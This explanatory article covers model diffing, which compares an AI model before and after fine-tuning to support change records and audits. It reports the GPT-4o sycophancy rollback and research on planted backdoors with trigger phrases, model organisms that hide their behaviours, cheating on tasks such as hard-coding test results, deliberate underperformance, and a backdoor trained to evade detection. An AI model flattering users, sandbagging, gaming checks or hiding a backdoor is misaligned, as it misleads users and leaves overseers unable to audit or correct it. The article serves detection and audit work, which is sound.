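# Records of What Fine-Tuning Changed Inside an AI Model, and Their Use in Audits

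## What would a record of fine-tuning changes be, and who would use it?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text. Companies that sell these models keep training them after release, and each round of training produces a different model, often under the same name. A change record would be a document stating what one of these rounds altered, with the evidence for it. The research behind such a record is called model diffing, in which investigators compare the model before and after the training to work out what changed.

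### What training alters

Suppose a retailer uses a language model to answer customers' written questions about orders and refunds. The answers are correct but curt, so the retailer asks the developer for a friendlier version.

The developer built the original model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learned to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which gave it grammar and general knowledge. Post-training then turned the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes its post-training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model first trains on ideal answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it then writes its own answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

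Making the retailer's model friendlier takes another round of training, called fine-tuning, on much less data than pretraining used. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) did nearly the same thing to five models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 1,617 real conversations containing 3,667 pairs of messages, rewrote each reply in a warmer style with the same content, and trained the models on the rewritten conversations.

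Training adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. The weights then stay fixed while customers use the model. A saved copy of the weights is called a snapshot. When a customer types "My parcel never came", the program cuts the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the numbers it receives and adds the result to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, explains that at any depth the model holds the starting numbers plus everything the layers so far have added. These intermediate numbers, called activations, differ from one message to the next, unlike the weights.

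At the end of its computation, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, and a gap of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as likely as another. Say the curt model scores "Your" at 5 and "Sorry" at 4 as the first word of its reply. If the friendliness training raises "Sorry" to 6 and leaves "Your" unchanged, "Sorry" goes from about 0.37 times as likely as "Your" to about 2.7 times as likely.

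An investigator can compare the retailer's two models at any of these points, or read their replies. Barez and colleagues call it behavioural to study only inputs and outputs, and mechanistic to study weights and activations.

### Where the idea came from

When a colleague edits a program, programmers usually review only the diff, meaning the added and removed lines that version-control software shows them. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the idea of doing the same for neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Chris Olah, who led that team, pitched the idea as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland the following year.

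The safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), then wrote up Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, and Olah replied that the description was pretty accurate. The post describes model diffing as a systematic comparison of models in terms of "high-level concepts and abstractions". Hubinger imagined an overseer following a model through training and watching it change. Lindsey and colleagues applied the idea nearer to product release, where a reviewer would concentrate on how a new model differs from one already in use. Their note also introduced the crosscoder, a tool that learns one shared dictionary of concepts for two models.

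The main argument for diffing is that it should be less work than studying a whole model. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) argue that the effects of fine-tuning should be easier to understand because it uses far less computing power than pretraining and has narrower aims. They add that many worrying behaviours emerge during fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites some supporting evidence from earlier work, which found that fine-tuned models' weights stay remarkably close to those of their pretrained versions and that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing abilities.

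The other argument is that comparing two models can reveal changes that nobody suspected. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that ordinary tests measure only what their designers thought of, and so miss unexpected shifts between revisions.

The software analogy has limits. A code diff is complete, and a programmer can read it. Subtracting one set of weights from another also gives a complete record of the change, but it consists of billions of small numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Someone has to translate them, and the translation can leave things out. The change also isn't always small. Training that makes a model much better at mathematics is a different sort of edit from training that makes its tone friendlier. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report,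 notes that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* said the model would save memories better and solve more technical problems, and that "subtle changes to the way it responds" would make it more proactive. But the new version also flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

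OpenAI published its longer explanation on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Before launch, results on OpenAI's test sets had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version had liked it. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

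It also admitted that its release notes had contained too little about the changes. OpenAI had already told users in August 2024 that it would like to say exactly how a new version's responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. On his blog that month, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted Ted Sanders of OpenAI as saying that "often we don't exactly know what will come out" and that the company did not want to create false confidence "with a shallow story".

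*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, and Dumas and colleagues open with the same suggestion. Neither group tried it on GPT-4o, so this remains a conjecture. OpenAI's testers did give a warning, but it wasn't specific enough to set against good metrics. If a comparison had shown, for example, a stronger internal response to the user's approval, it would have made the testers' concern more specific, but somebody would still have had to decide that it outweighed users' thumbs-up ratings.

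Comparing the two GPT-4o versions might also have been harder than the retailer's case suggests. OpenAI says that each such update involves new post-training, and that post-training starts from a pretrained model. If so, the April version may have been trained from the same pretrained model as the version it replaced, not from that version itself, and the difference between them would include everything that the two post-training runs did differently.

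### Four claims a record might make

"What changed?" can call for answers of very different strength. It helps to separate four claims, from the easiest to establish to the hardest.

The identity claim is that this is, or is not, the same model as before. A developer can support it with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the weights file that changes if any number in the file changes. The claim covers only the weights. OpenAI's first repair to GPT-4o in April 2025 changed the model's standing instructions but not its weights. In January 2026, according to its release notes, OpenAI accidentally lowered one of the settings for how long GPT-5.2 thinks before it answers, and restored it on 4 February. In both cases, customers got different behaviour from weights that may well have been identical.

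The next kind of claim is the training claim, that training of a certain kind took place. The retailer's developer might state that it fine-tuned the model on 3,000 rewritten replies and used no reinforcement learning. The developer knows whether this is true, but an outsider has to trust the developer or find traces of the training in the model. Even a true training claim is little guide to the training's effects. In the version of the warmth study that *Nature* published, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the researchers also trained three of their models with the same procedure and conversations, changing only the tone of the replies from warm to cold. The warm models made consistently more errors than the originals, while the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

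A change claim names specific effects, for example that the model now apologises more and agrees more often with customers who have misread the refund policy. Investigators can check each item separately, by provoking the behaviour or by altering the relevant activations and watching whether the behaviour comes and goes. An item can pass such a check and still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction in a model's activations that makes it more or less likely to refuse requests, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

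Most people would like to know that nothing else of importance changed, but no list of findings can prove this completeness claim. For example, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests could have reported in good faith that the model had become friendlier and was otherwise unchanged. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that errors on factual questions, medical questions and questions about conspiracy theories rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and warm models were also markedly more likely to endorse a user's mistaken belief. Retailers routinely deal with customers who are both upset and mistaken, for example about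 the returns deadline.

A developer could defend a weaker version of the claim that the record is complete by stating how it searched for changes and how often those searches caught changes of a given size in trials. Someone would still have to judge which changes are important, since a shift that a retailer can ignore may matter a great deal in a medical service.

### Who would use a record, and for what

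The developer's own release board, which decides whether to ship an update, hold it back, or order unplanned tests, would see the record first. After the April episode, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence. A record would give such a board evidence-backed claims about what fine-tuning changed, the sort of input it lacked that April.

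A business customer decides whether to move to the new version and, if so, which of its own tests to repeat, but some customers do not get that choice. OpenAI sold GPT-4o both as dated snapshots and as a "latest" version, which always pointed to whatever model ChatGPT was running, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*. A retailer using the "latest" version would have received the sycophantic update without choosing to.

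An outside auditor needs to know how much of the last audit still holds and where to focus a limited number of hours. False alarms are less of a problem for an auditor than omissions. Jiralerspong and Bricken make this argument for their own method, which in a simulation found more of the real differences between two models but also reported more spurious ones.

A regulator has to decide whether an updated model still counts as the model it assessed or the developer must provide a new assessment. To decide, the regulator needs a change claim and at least the weaker form of the completeness claim. The identity claim doesn't help, because every retraining alters the weights, even when the effect is trivial.

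If a person came to harm after a conversation on 28 April 2025, a court would first have to establish which version of GPT-4o they had used. It could have been the new version, with its original or altered instructions, or the restored earlier version. The court could then ask what OpenAI knew about the difference. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so much of the evidence would have to come from the snapshots and records the company kept.

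### Model organisms

All of these users would want to know how often the method behind a record misses something. Nobody can measure this for a commercial model, because nobody has a complete account of what fine-tuning changed to compare the record against. Dumas and colleagues had this problem when they compared Google's small model Gemma 2 2B before and after its chat training. Several methods produced findings that made sense, but the researchers could not rank the methods objectively without a known answer.

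Researchers address this problem by training a model to have a known odd behaviour and then testing whether a method finds it. They call such a model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of less convenient creatures. The idea is about as old as model diffing. Hubinger's 2019 post describes an "auditing game" on the Clarity team in which one researcher tampered with an image classifier, for instance so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then had to use the network's internals to work out what had changed, without looking at its mistakes.

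Researchers can plant a wider range of changes in language models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested its method on ten model organisms, including models that had learned false facts and models that had learned a word-guessing game with a taboo word. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes a model that learned five ways to cheat on its tasks, such as hard-coding the expected test results and choosing a lenient grader. *AuditBench* (2026) points out that a useful organism must also conceal what was planted, because a model that reveals it when asked is trivial to catch and a poor stand-in for one that would hide it. The same paper describes a game in which three of four teams of human auditors found a hidden objective. Such games are hard to repeat because auditors who have learned the answer cannot play again, which is one reason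 to build large sets of organisms and run automated tools on them.

The makers of an organism know what they meant to train into it, but not everything else the training changed. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, trained for warmth, and the training also produced medical errors. An organism therefore provides a good answer key for a change claim but only a partial one for a completeness claim. Scale is another limit. The organisms that Kassem and colleagues used had between 1 and 9 billion weights and came from narrow fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI's April update combined several adjustments in a full commercial model.

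## What do the changed weights show?

Subtracting a model's old weights from its new ones gives a complete but unreadable record of the change. The record does show which parts of the model the training changed, because each part of each layer has its own weights. Most researchers who study weight differences are trying to find out what the change means, for example whether the model became friendlier or learned to flatter.

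### Size and direction

Most of a layer's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, using the weights in one row of the matrix. If W_old and W_new are the same matrix before and after fine-tuning, the difference matrix is ΔW = W_new − W_old. For any input *a*, fine-tuning changes the matrix's output by ΔW × *a*.

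Suppose one matrix in the retailer's model had only two inputs and two outputs. Before the friendliness training its rows were (10, 2) and (1, 5), and afterwards they were (13, 6) and (7, 13). The difference matrix then has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Its norm, a measure of overall size, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. That sum is 9 + 16 + 36 + 64 = 125, so the norm is about 11.2. An investigator who computes the norm of every difference matrix can see which layers changed most.

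The second row of this small matrix is twice the first, so the change multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 4, adds the results, then adds that sum once to the first output and twice to the second. The input (3, 4) gives a sum of 25, so the outputs change by 25 and 50. The input (4, −3) gives 12 − 12 = 0, so the fine-tuning does not change the outputs. A matrix like this has rank one, which means it responds to a single input direction, here (3, 4), and changes the output along a single direction, here (1, 2).

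Real difference matrices are messier, but a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, strongest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, v is the input direction and u is the output direction, both scaled to length 1, and the singular value σ is the strength. The ᵀ turns v into a row, so that u and v multiply out to a full matrix. The retailer's matrix has only one piece, with v = (0.6, 0.8), u ≈ (0.45, 0.89) and σ ≈ 11.2. The squares of the singular values add up to the square of the norm, so an investigator can calculate how much of a change the first few pieces account for.

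There is some reason to think the strongest pieces are meaningful. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) consider a matrix trained repeatedly on a single input. Each training step adds a rank-one matrix whose input direction is that input, so the total change stays at rank one however long training lasts. Training on thousands of different texts doesn't produce such a simple change, but a correction that recurs across many similar texts could plausibly build up into a strong piece.

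### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the leading method of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, forces the change to have low rank from the start. The developer freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change, ΔW = BA. For example, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so the developer trains only 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many. The update responds to at most 16 independent input directions out of 4,096. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes, for image generators, that the update does not respond to an input perpendicular to all of them.

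*LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why so few numbers can be enough. Leading models need more than a trillion weights to store the patterns in tens of trillions of tokens of text, but post-training adds far less information.

The trained pair of thin matrices is called an adapter, and developers can share it as a small separate file. An adapter gives an auditor a ready-made weight difference, but two files that look different can contain the same update, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product unchanged. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts each update to a standard form before training a classifier to recognise what an adapter is for.

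At rank one, each adapted matrix has a single input direction, and researchers can see which texts activate it. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes a model trained to reason in which one direction responds consistently to the word "Wait" and another responds to single-letter variables in mathematics. The paper calls these examples cherry-picked, so they show that some directions are readable, but not how many.

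### Task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues (2023) found an early sign that weight differences carry meaning. They treated all the weight differences from one fine-tuning as a single "task vector". They found that adding the vector to a model's weights strengthened the trained ability and subtracting it weakened that ability, as Zhong and Raghunathan recount. Cao and colleagues (2025) transferred the weight difference produced by instruction training to another model of the same architecture, which then behaved as if it had received the training too.

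This is good evidence that the weight difference contains the behaviour, but the difference doesn't separate one behaviour from another. The task vector of a warmth-trained model like those of Ibrahim and colleagues would contain both the warmth and the extra medical errors, so adding or subtracting it would change both. To list the changes separately, an investigator has to break the difference into parts.

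### Singular directions as detectors

*Watch the Weights* uses the strongest parts of the weight difference to detect unusual conversations. In each layer, two matrices write the layer's results into the activations. Zhong and Raghunathan decompose the difference in each matrix and keep its 20 strongest output directions, which makes 40 per layer. They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and measure how closely each token's activations line up with each direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. They record the lowest and highest values for each direction, and any later conversation with a value outside these ranges raises an alarm.

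The procedure needs no example of the bad behaviour, and its false-alarm rate can be bounded. If all conversations come from the same ordinary traffic, the *n*th one has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new high on a given direction and a 1/*n* chance of setting a new low. With *t* directions, the chance that this conversation raises a false alarm is at most 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound is about 5% after 50,000 conversations.

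The measured rates were lower. Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with a planted backdoor, which comply with harmful requests only when a secret trigger phrase appears. They also tested models that had undergone unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget a subject.

| What the fine-tuning did | Uses caught by the end of the reply | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
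| Backdoor through LoRA, five triggers | 67% for one, 100% for four | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor through full fine-tuning, three triggers | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor through reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.74% |
| Unlearning of harmful content in general | 95% | 0.90% |

On the reinforcement-learning backdoors, the method did far better than BEAT, a detector that uses only a model's outputs. At a 2% false-alarm rate, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of the triggered prompts, depending on the model.

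Zhong and Raghunathan summarize their backdoor results as 93% to 100%, but their table also includes a result of 67%. They attribute the low figure to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in ordinary traffic. When they repeated the training with rare trigger words, the share caught before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share caught by the end of the reply rose only to 70%. The choice of trigger words therefore seems to explain part of the problem at best.

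Detecting a backdoor when somebody uses it helps the company running the model, but an auditor needs findings to record beforehand. To get such findings, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million transcripts through three public models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ten transcripts with the highest values and the ten with the lowest along each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of these summaries mentioned emoji, compared with two for Llama 3.1 8B and one for OLMo 7B. Given 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies and Llama in 6%, as the counts would suggest. But OLMo used them in 26% with only one emoji direction, so the number of directions is only a rough guide to behaviour.

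Because OLMo's training data is public, the summaries could also be checked against it. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the samples, yet no summary mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that data can be present in training without changing behaviour. That may be right, but the same explanation could be given for anything the summaries missed. The audit also cannot detect a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the transcripts.

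Zhong and Raghunathan tested what the directions do more directly in the unlearned models. When they removed the suspicious directions from the activations of the model that had unlearned hazardous biology, it recovered 77% of its original performance on a test of that subject. The training had mostly made the knowledge harder to reach, so a change record stating that the developer had deleted it would have been wrong.

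### Telling one fine-tune from another

Some researchers try to interpret the weight difference without running the fine-tuned model. One way is to find which words a singular direction favours. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) did this for three adapters trained on ALFWorld, a text-based game, and found that in every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked highest for at least one direction. The words were relevant to the game but could not be used to tell the adapters apart.

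Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ran into the same problem while looking for trigger phrases. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acts on it. Two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the ranking measured came from the base model. To correct for this, Khilar made several harmless fine-tunes and scored each token by how far it stood out from its usual level in them. The top-scoring token then belonged to the real trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models with well under a billion weights. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

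That result is striking for a method that never runs the suspect model, but it may not hold up. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can train a backdoor that evades it and works just as well. In related work that Khilar cites, a detector of poisoned adapters was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but not much better than guessing on models with 7 billion.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, had more success at that size with a narrower question, how far a fine-tune had trained a model to comply with harmful requests. They first fine-tune the base model separately on harmful answers, refusals and ordinary useful tasks, and average the weight differences within each group. Their method, TRACE, then finds the mix of harmful and harmless averages that best fits an unknown fine-tune's weight difference,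 and reports the harmful share as its score. On four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, a higher proportion of harmful examples in the training data almost always gave a higher score, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992.

To rule out the possibility that TRACE was simply responding to harmful subject matter, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical harmful questions, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. TRACE scored a randomly chosen compliant model above a randomly chosen refusing one about 99% of the time. This makes it promising as support for claims about training, such as a developer's statement that it did not train a model to comply with harmful requests. However, TRACE is limited by the models it uses as references. On backdoored models it did worse than chance, at 23%, and adding backdoored models to the references raised that only to 72%.

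Bao and colleagues also tried the singular directions from *Watch the Weights* on their task and got 57% to 66%. I would not conclude much from this comparison.

Zhong and Raghunathan built the method to flag single conversations, but Bao and colleagues applied it to different matrices and used it to grade whole models.

### Teaching a model to describe its own change

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to get a model to describe changes to its own weights in plain words. They made 4,760 rank-one updates to a model, each of which made it favour a different topic, such as basketball, but only when a message began with a particular code. They then trained one more adapter on 4,660 of these updates. With both an update and the adapter switched on, the model had to answer "What topic were you trained on?"

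Another language model graded the answers given with the adapter on 100 held-out updates. They averaged 4.76 out of 5 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma3-4B. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21 and 1.12. The adapter also worked when the secret code was an invisible space character, which had not appeared in its training.

The method failed in two ways that matter for an audit. First, the topic adapters transferred poorly to updates trained on news stories, scoring 1.25 and 1.08, while adapters trained for that task scored 4.22 and 4.56. Second, the method could not identify triggers. When Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to name the secret code, it got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. They suspect that finding a trigger is harder in principle than finding the behavior it sets off, much as it is easier to see what a program can print than to find the password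 that makes it print.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, improved the transfer by using a 70-billion-weight model and hundreds of training examples of more varied kinds. They tested the result on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that conceal their planted behaviours. An automated auditor with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool. The auditor had ten guesses per model and no penalty for wrong ones, which favours a tool that reports too much. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter tends to report the behaviours it was trained on even in models that lack them. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers from two models that had this behaviour, and in 15.8% of answers from models that did not.

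A newer system, *LoRAcles*, was trained on up to 100,000 adapters and did better still on AuditBench. It was also the first to have some success at describing triggers in words, at least triggers defined by meaning. Such results depend heavily on how strictly the judge marks. According to the page for one version, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, that version's peak score is 48.2%, and looser descriptions of the planted behaviours inflate scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

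Somebody deliberately planted the behaviours in all of these models, whereas GPT-4o's sycophancy was a side effect. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied that harder case in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 fine-tunes that people had published for their own purposes, measured how each one's responses to harmful requests had shifted, and trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither. On unfamiliar fine-tunes and unfamiliar kinds of harm, their best adapter was right 56.3% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 51.9% for Gemma 3 12B. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 48.4% and 51.0% of the time. Self-description of side effects is still far from being evidence an auditor could rely on alone.

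A fluent description of a model's weights can also come from the reader's expectations. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested a general-purpose language model on raw weights without special training, and found that the class names it gave came largely from its prior knowledge of public datasets. Special training doesn't remove the risk. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), a model learning to predict a small network's output from its weights at one point found a shortcut that skipped the weight matrices.

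### Does one model descend from another?

Subtracting the original weights requires knowing which model was fine-tuned, and the publisher may not disclose it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models began from the same random weights. Every network starts pretraining with random weights, so two models that different developers trained from scratch start with unrelated weights.

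Their test works because the units inside a layer have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections gives a model that behaves identically. If two models are unrelated, they should look no more alike with their units in the actual order than with one model's units shuffled. If one descends from the other, each unit still resembles the unit in the same position in the other model, and shuffling removes that resemblance. For unrelated models, the chance that the actual order matches better than all of 99 shuffled copies is 1 in 100. A faster version pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other model and checks whether the pairs follow the original order, which can reduce the chance of a coincidental match almost to zero.

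Zhu and colleagues compared the weights of 21 public models of the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs out of 210. These included pairs with Llemma, a descendant that had been trained on 750 billion further tokens. Comparing outputs would not have worked, because CodeLlama's outputs differ more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models' outputs do. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

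A positive result can refute a developer's claim to have trained a model from scratch. It doesn't show which model came first, whether both descend from a third, or what any undisclosed fine-tuning was for. A negative result doesn't rule out copying, because a developer can train a fresh network on another model's outputs, and the test counts the copy as independent. The test also couldn't settle how OpenAI made the April version of GPT-4o, because two separate post-training runs from one pretrained model would come out as related, just as a model and its fine-tuned version would.

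Someone can hide a model's origin by reordering its units, which defeats the simple test and makes subtracting one model's weights from the other's useless. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust test that first matches up the units of the two models. It doesn't give exact odds, but it still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 after they had retrained individual blocks of its layers from scratch.

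### Limits of the weight difference

Comparing weights requires access to both the base model and the fine-tuned model. Anyone can compare open-weight models if the developer also released the base model. For ChatGPT, only OpenAI and those it gives access to the weights could make the comparison.

The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to the size of its effect. In tests by Bao and colleagues, the norm alone ranked a harmful fine-tune above a harmless one only 64% to 74% of the time. Khilar cites the TrojFM attack, which planted a working backdoor in Llama 3 8B by changing about one weight in five million. A regulator therefore could not safely exempt updates whose norm falls below some threshold. Goldwasser and colleagues have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a few simple kinds of network so that no efficient inspection of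 the weights will find it. Khilar notes that these proofs cover attackers who construct the weights directly, and that backdoors installed through fine-tuning may be easier to find.

Conversely, different weight changes can produce the same behaviour. Bao and colleagues trained models towards the same harmful objective with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. In three of four models, the two weight changes had almost unrelated directions, with cosine similarities below 0.01. A list of known harmful directions would therefore miss many models trained towards the same objective by a different method. TRACE was more reliable because its ranking of models by harmful share largely carried over from one kind of fine-tuning to the other.

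Even a clear trace may not be in the weights that produce the behaviour. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had scanned, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. To find out which changes a behaviour depends on, an investigator has to run the model with parts of the update missing. *From LoRA to Language* ran this test on an adapter that had learned to win a game while following a particular rule. With only the updates to its attention matrices, which move information between tokens, the model still won 77% of its games but followed the rule in 7%. With only the updates to the remaining matrices, which process each token separately, it won 92% of its games and followed the rule in 92%, about the same as with the full adapter.

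## What do changes in activations and output probabilities show?

An investigator can also run the old and new models on the same text and compare their activations or logits, without comparing weights. The text doesn't have to be related to the fine-tuning, which helps when the investigator doesn't know what the fine-tuning was for.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder and colleagues introduced a simple way to compare activations, the Activation Difference Lens, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each passage. For each of the five positions, they subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all the passages:

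δ = average of (h_new − h_old)

Averaging cancels changes that depend on the passage and keeps any shift that is the same on every passage. Suppose each activation in the retailer's model had only two numbers. On one passage, the friendliness training changes the first token's activation from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1.3), and on another from (−1, 4) to (−0.5, 3.7). The differences are (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, −0.3), and their average is (0.5, 0).

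A real average difference has far more numbers, and researchers have two ways to turn it into words. One is the logit lens, which converts the difference directly into logits, as if it were the output of the model's last layer. The tokens with the highest logits give a rough idea of what the difference means, but this method skips the processing that the second half of the model would have done.

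Patchscope uses the fine-tuned model itself to translate the activation difference into tokens. The model receives a prompt that repeats a few words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. The researchers replace the middle-layer activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference. Because the prompt's pattern is to repeat whatever is at that position, the model's most likely next tokens serve as a translation. These tokens depend on the scale, so Minder and colleagues try 30 scales and use another language model to pick the one whose top tokens form the most coherent set.

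In the last step, called steering, the researchers add a scaled copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token as it writes a reply. This exaggerates the shift that training produced. Too large a scale turns the reply into nonsense, so they search for the largest one at which at least 8 of 10 test replies still make sense. One model had acquired a preference for cats in training. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee".

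### Tests on model organisms

Minder and colleagues tried the method on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty organisms had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to play a guessing game while hiding a secret word. Another six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The cat-loving model, trained on number sequences, was an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it.

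Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model and the kind of organism. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments", even though the passages were random web text.

To test whether the tokens and steered replies would help an investigator, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could send a few prompts to both models and then had to describe what the training was for. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and a 4 required specific details.

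| What the agent had | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| No lens results and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

With the lens, the agent identified the broad objective more than twice as often and got the details right about 30 times as often. The second ratio is large mainly because the agent got almost no details right without the lens. Even with the lens, it scored below 4 on 70% of the organisms. In a change record, the method would therefore more often support a statement that the model was trained on something about baking than a list of the false baking facts it learned.

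Language models do much of the judging here. Three models' ratings of which tokens were relevant agreed only moderately, scoring 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But all three rated the tokens from the activation difference as far more relevant than those from the ordinary activations of either the base or the fine-tuned model.

### Why narrow training is so easy to read

A model trained on baking documents surprisingly carries a trace of baking even when it reads the start of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always representing baking, and nothing in the training data penalises this.

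They tested the idea by undoing only the shift. If *d* is the difference scaled to length 1, they replace the fine-tuned activation with

h_new + ((h_old − h_new) · d) d

This restores the activation's old value along *d* and leaves everything else as fine-tuning made it. The models then predicted their fine-tuning documents less well, so the shift had helped them predict those documents. Two of the three models predicted ordinary text better without the shift, as one would expect if it was overfitting. The result for the third model was unclear because replacing its activations in almost any direction disrupted it.

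If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 false documents in the training set and added up to 80,000 passages of ordinary web text. Adding just 4,000 passages reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent no longer averaged above 2 on any model. In an earlier blog post, *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, the researchers explain that unrelated text must be present from the start of training so that a strong constant shift is never the best solution.

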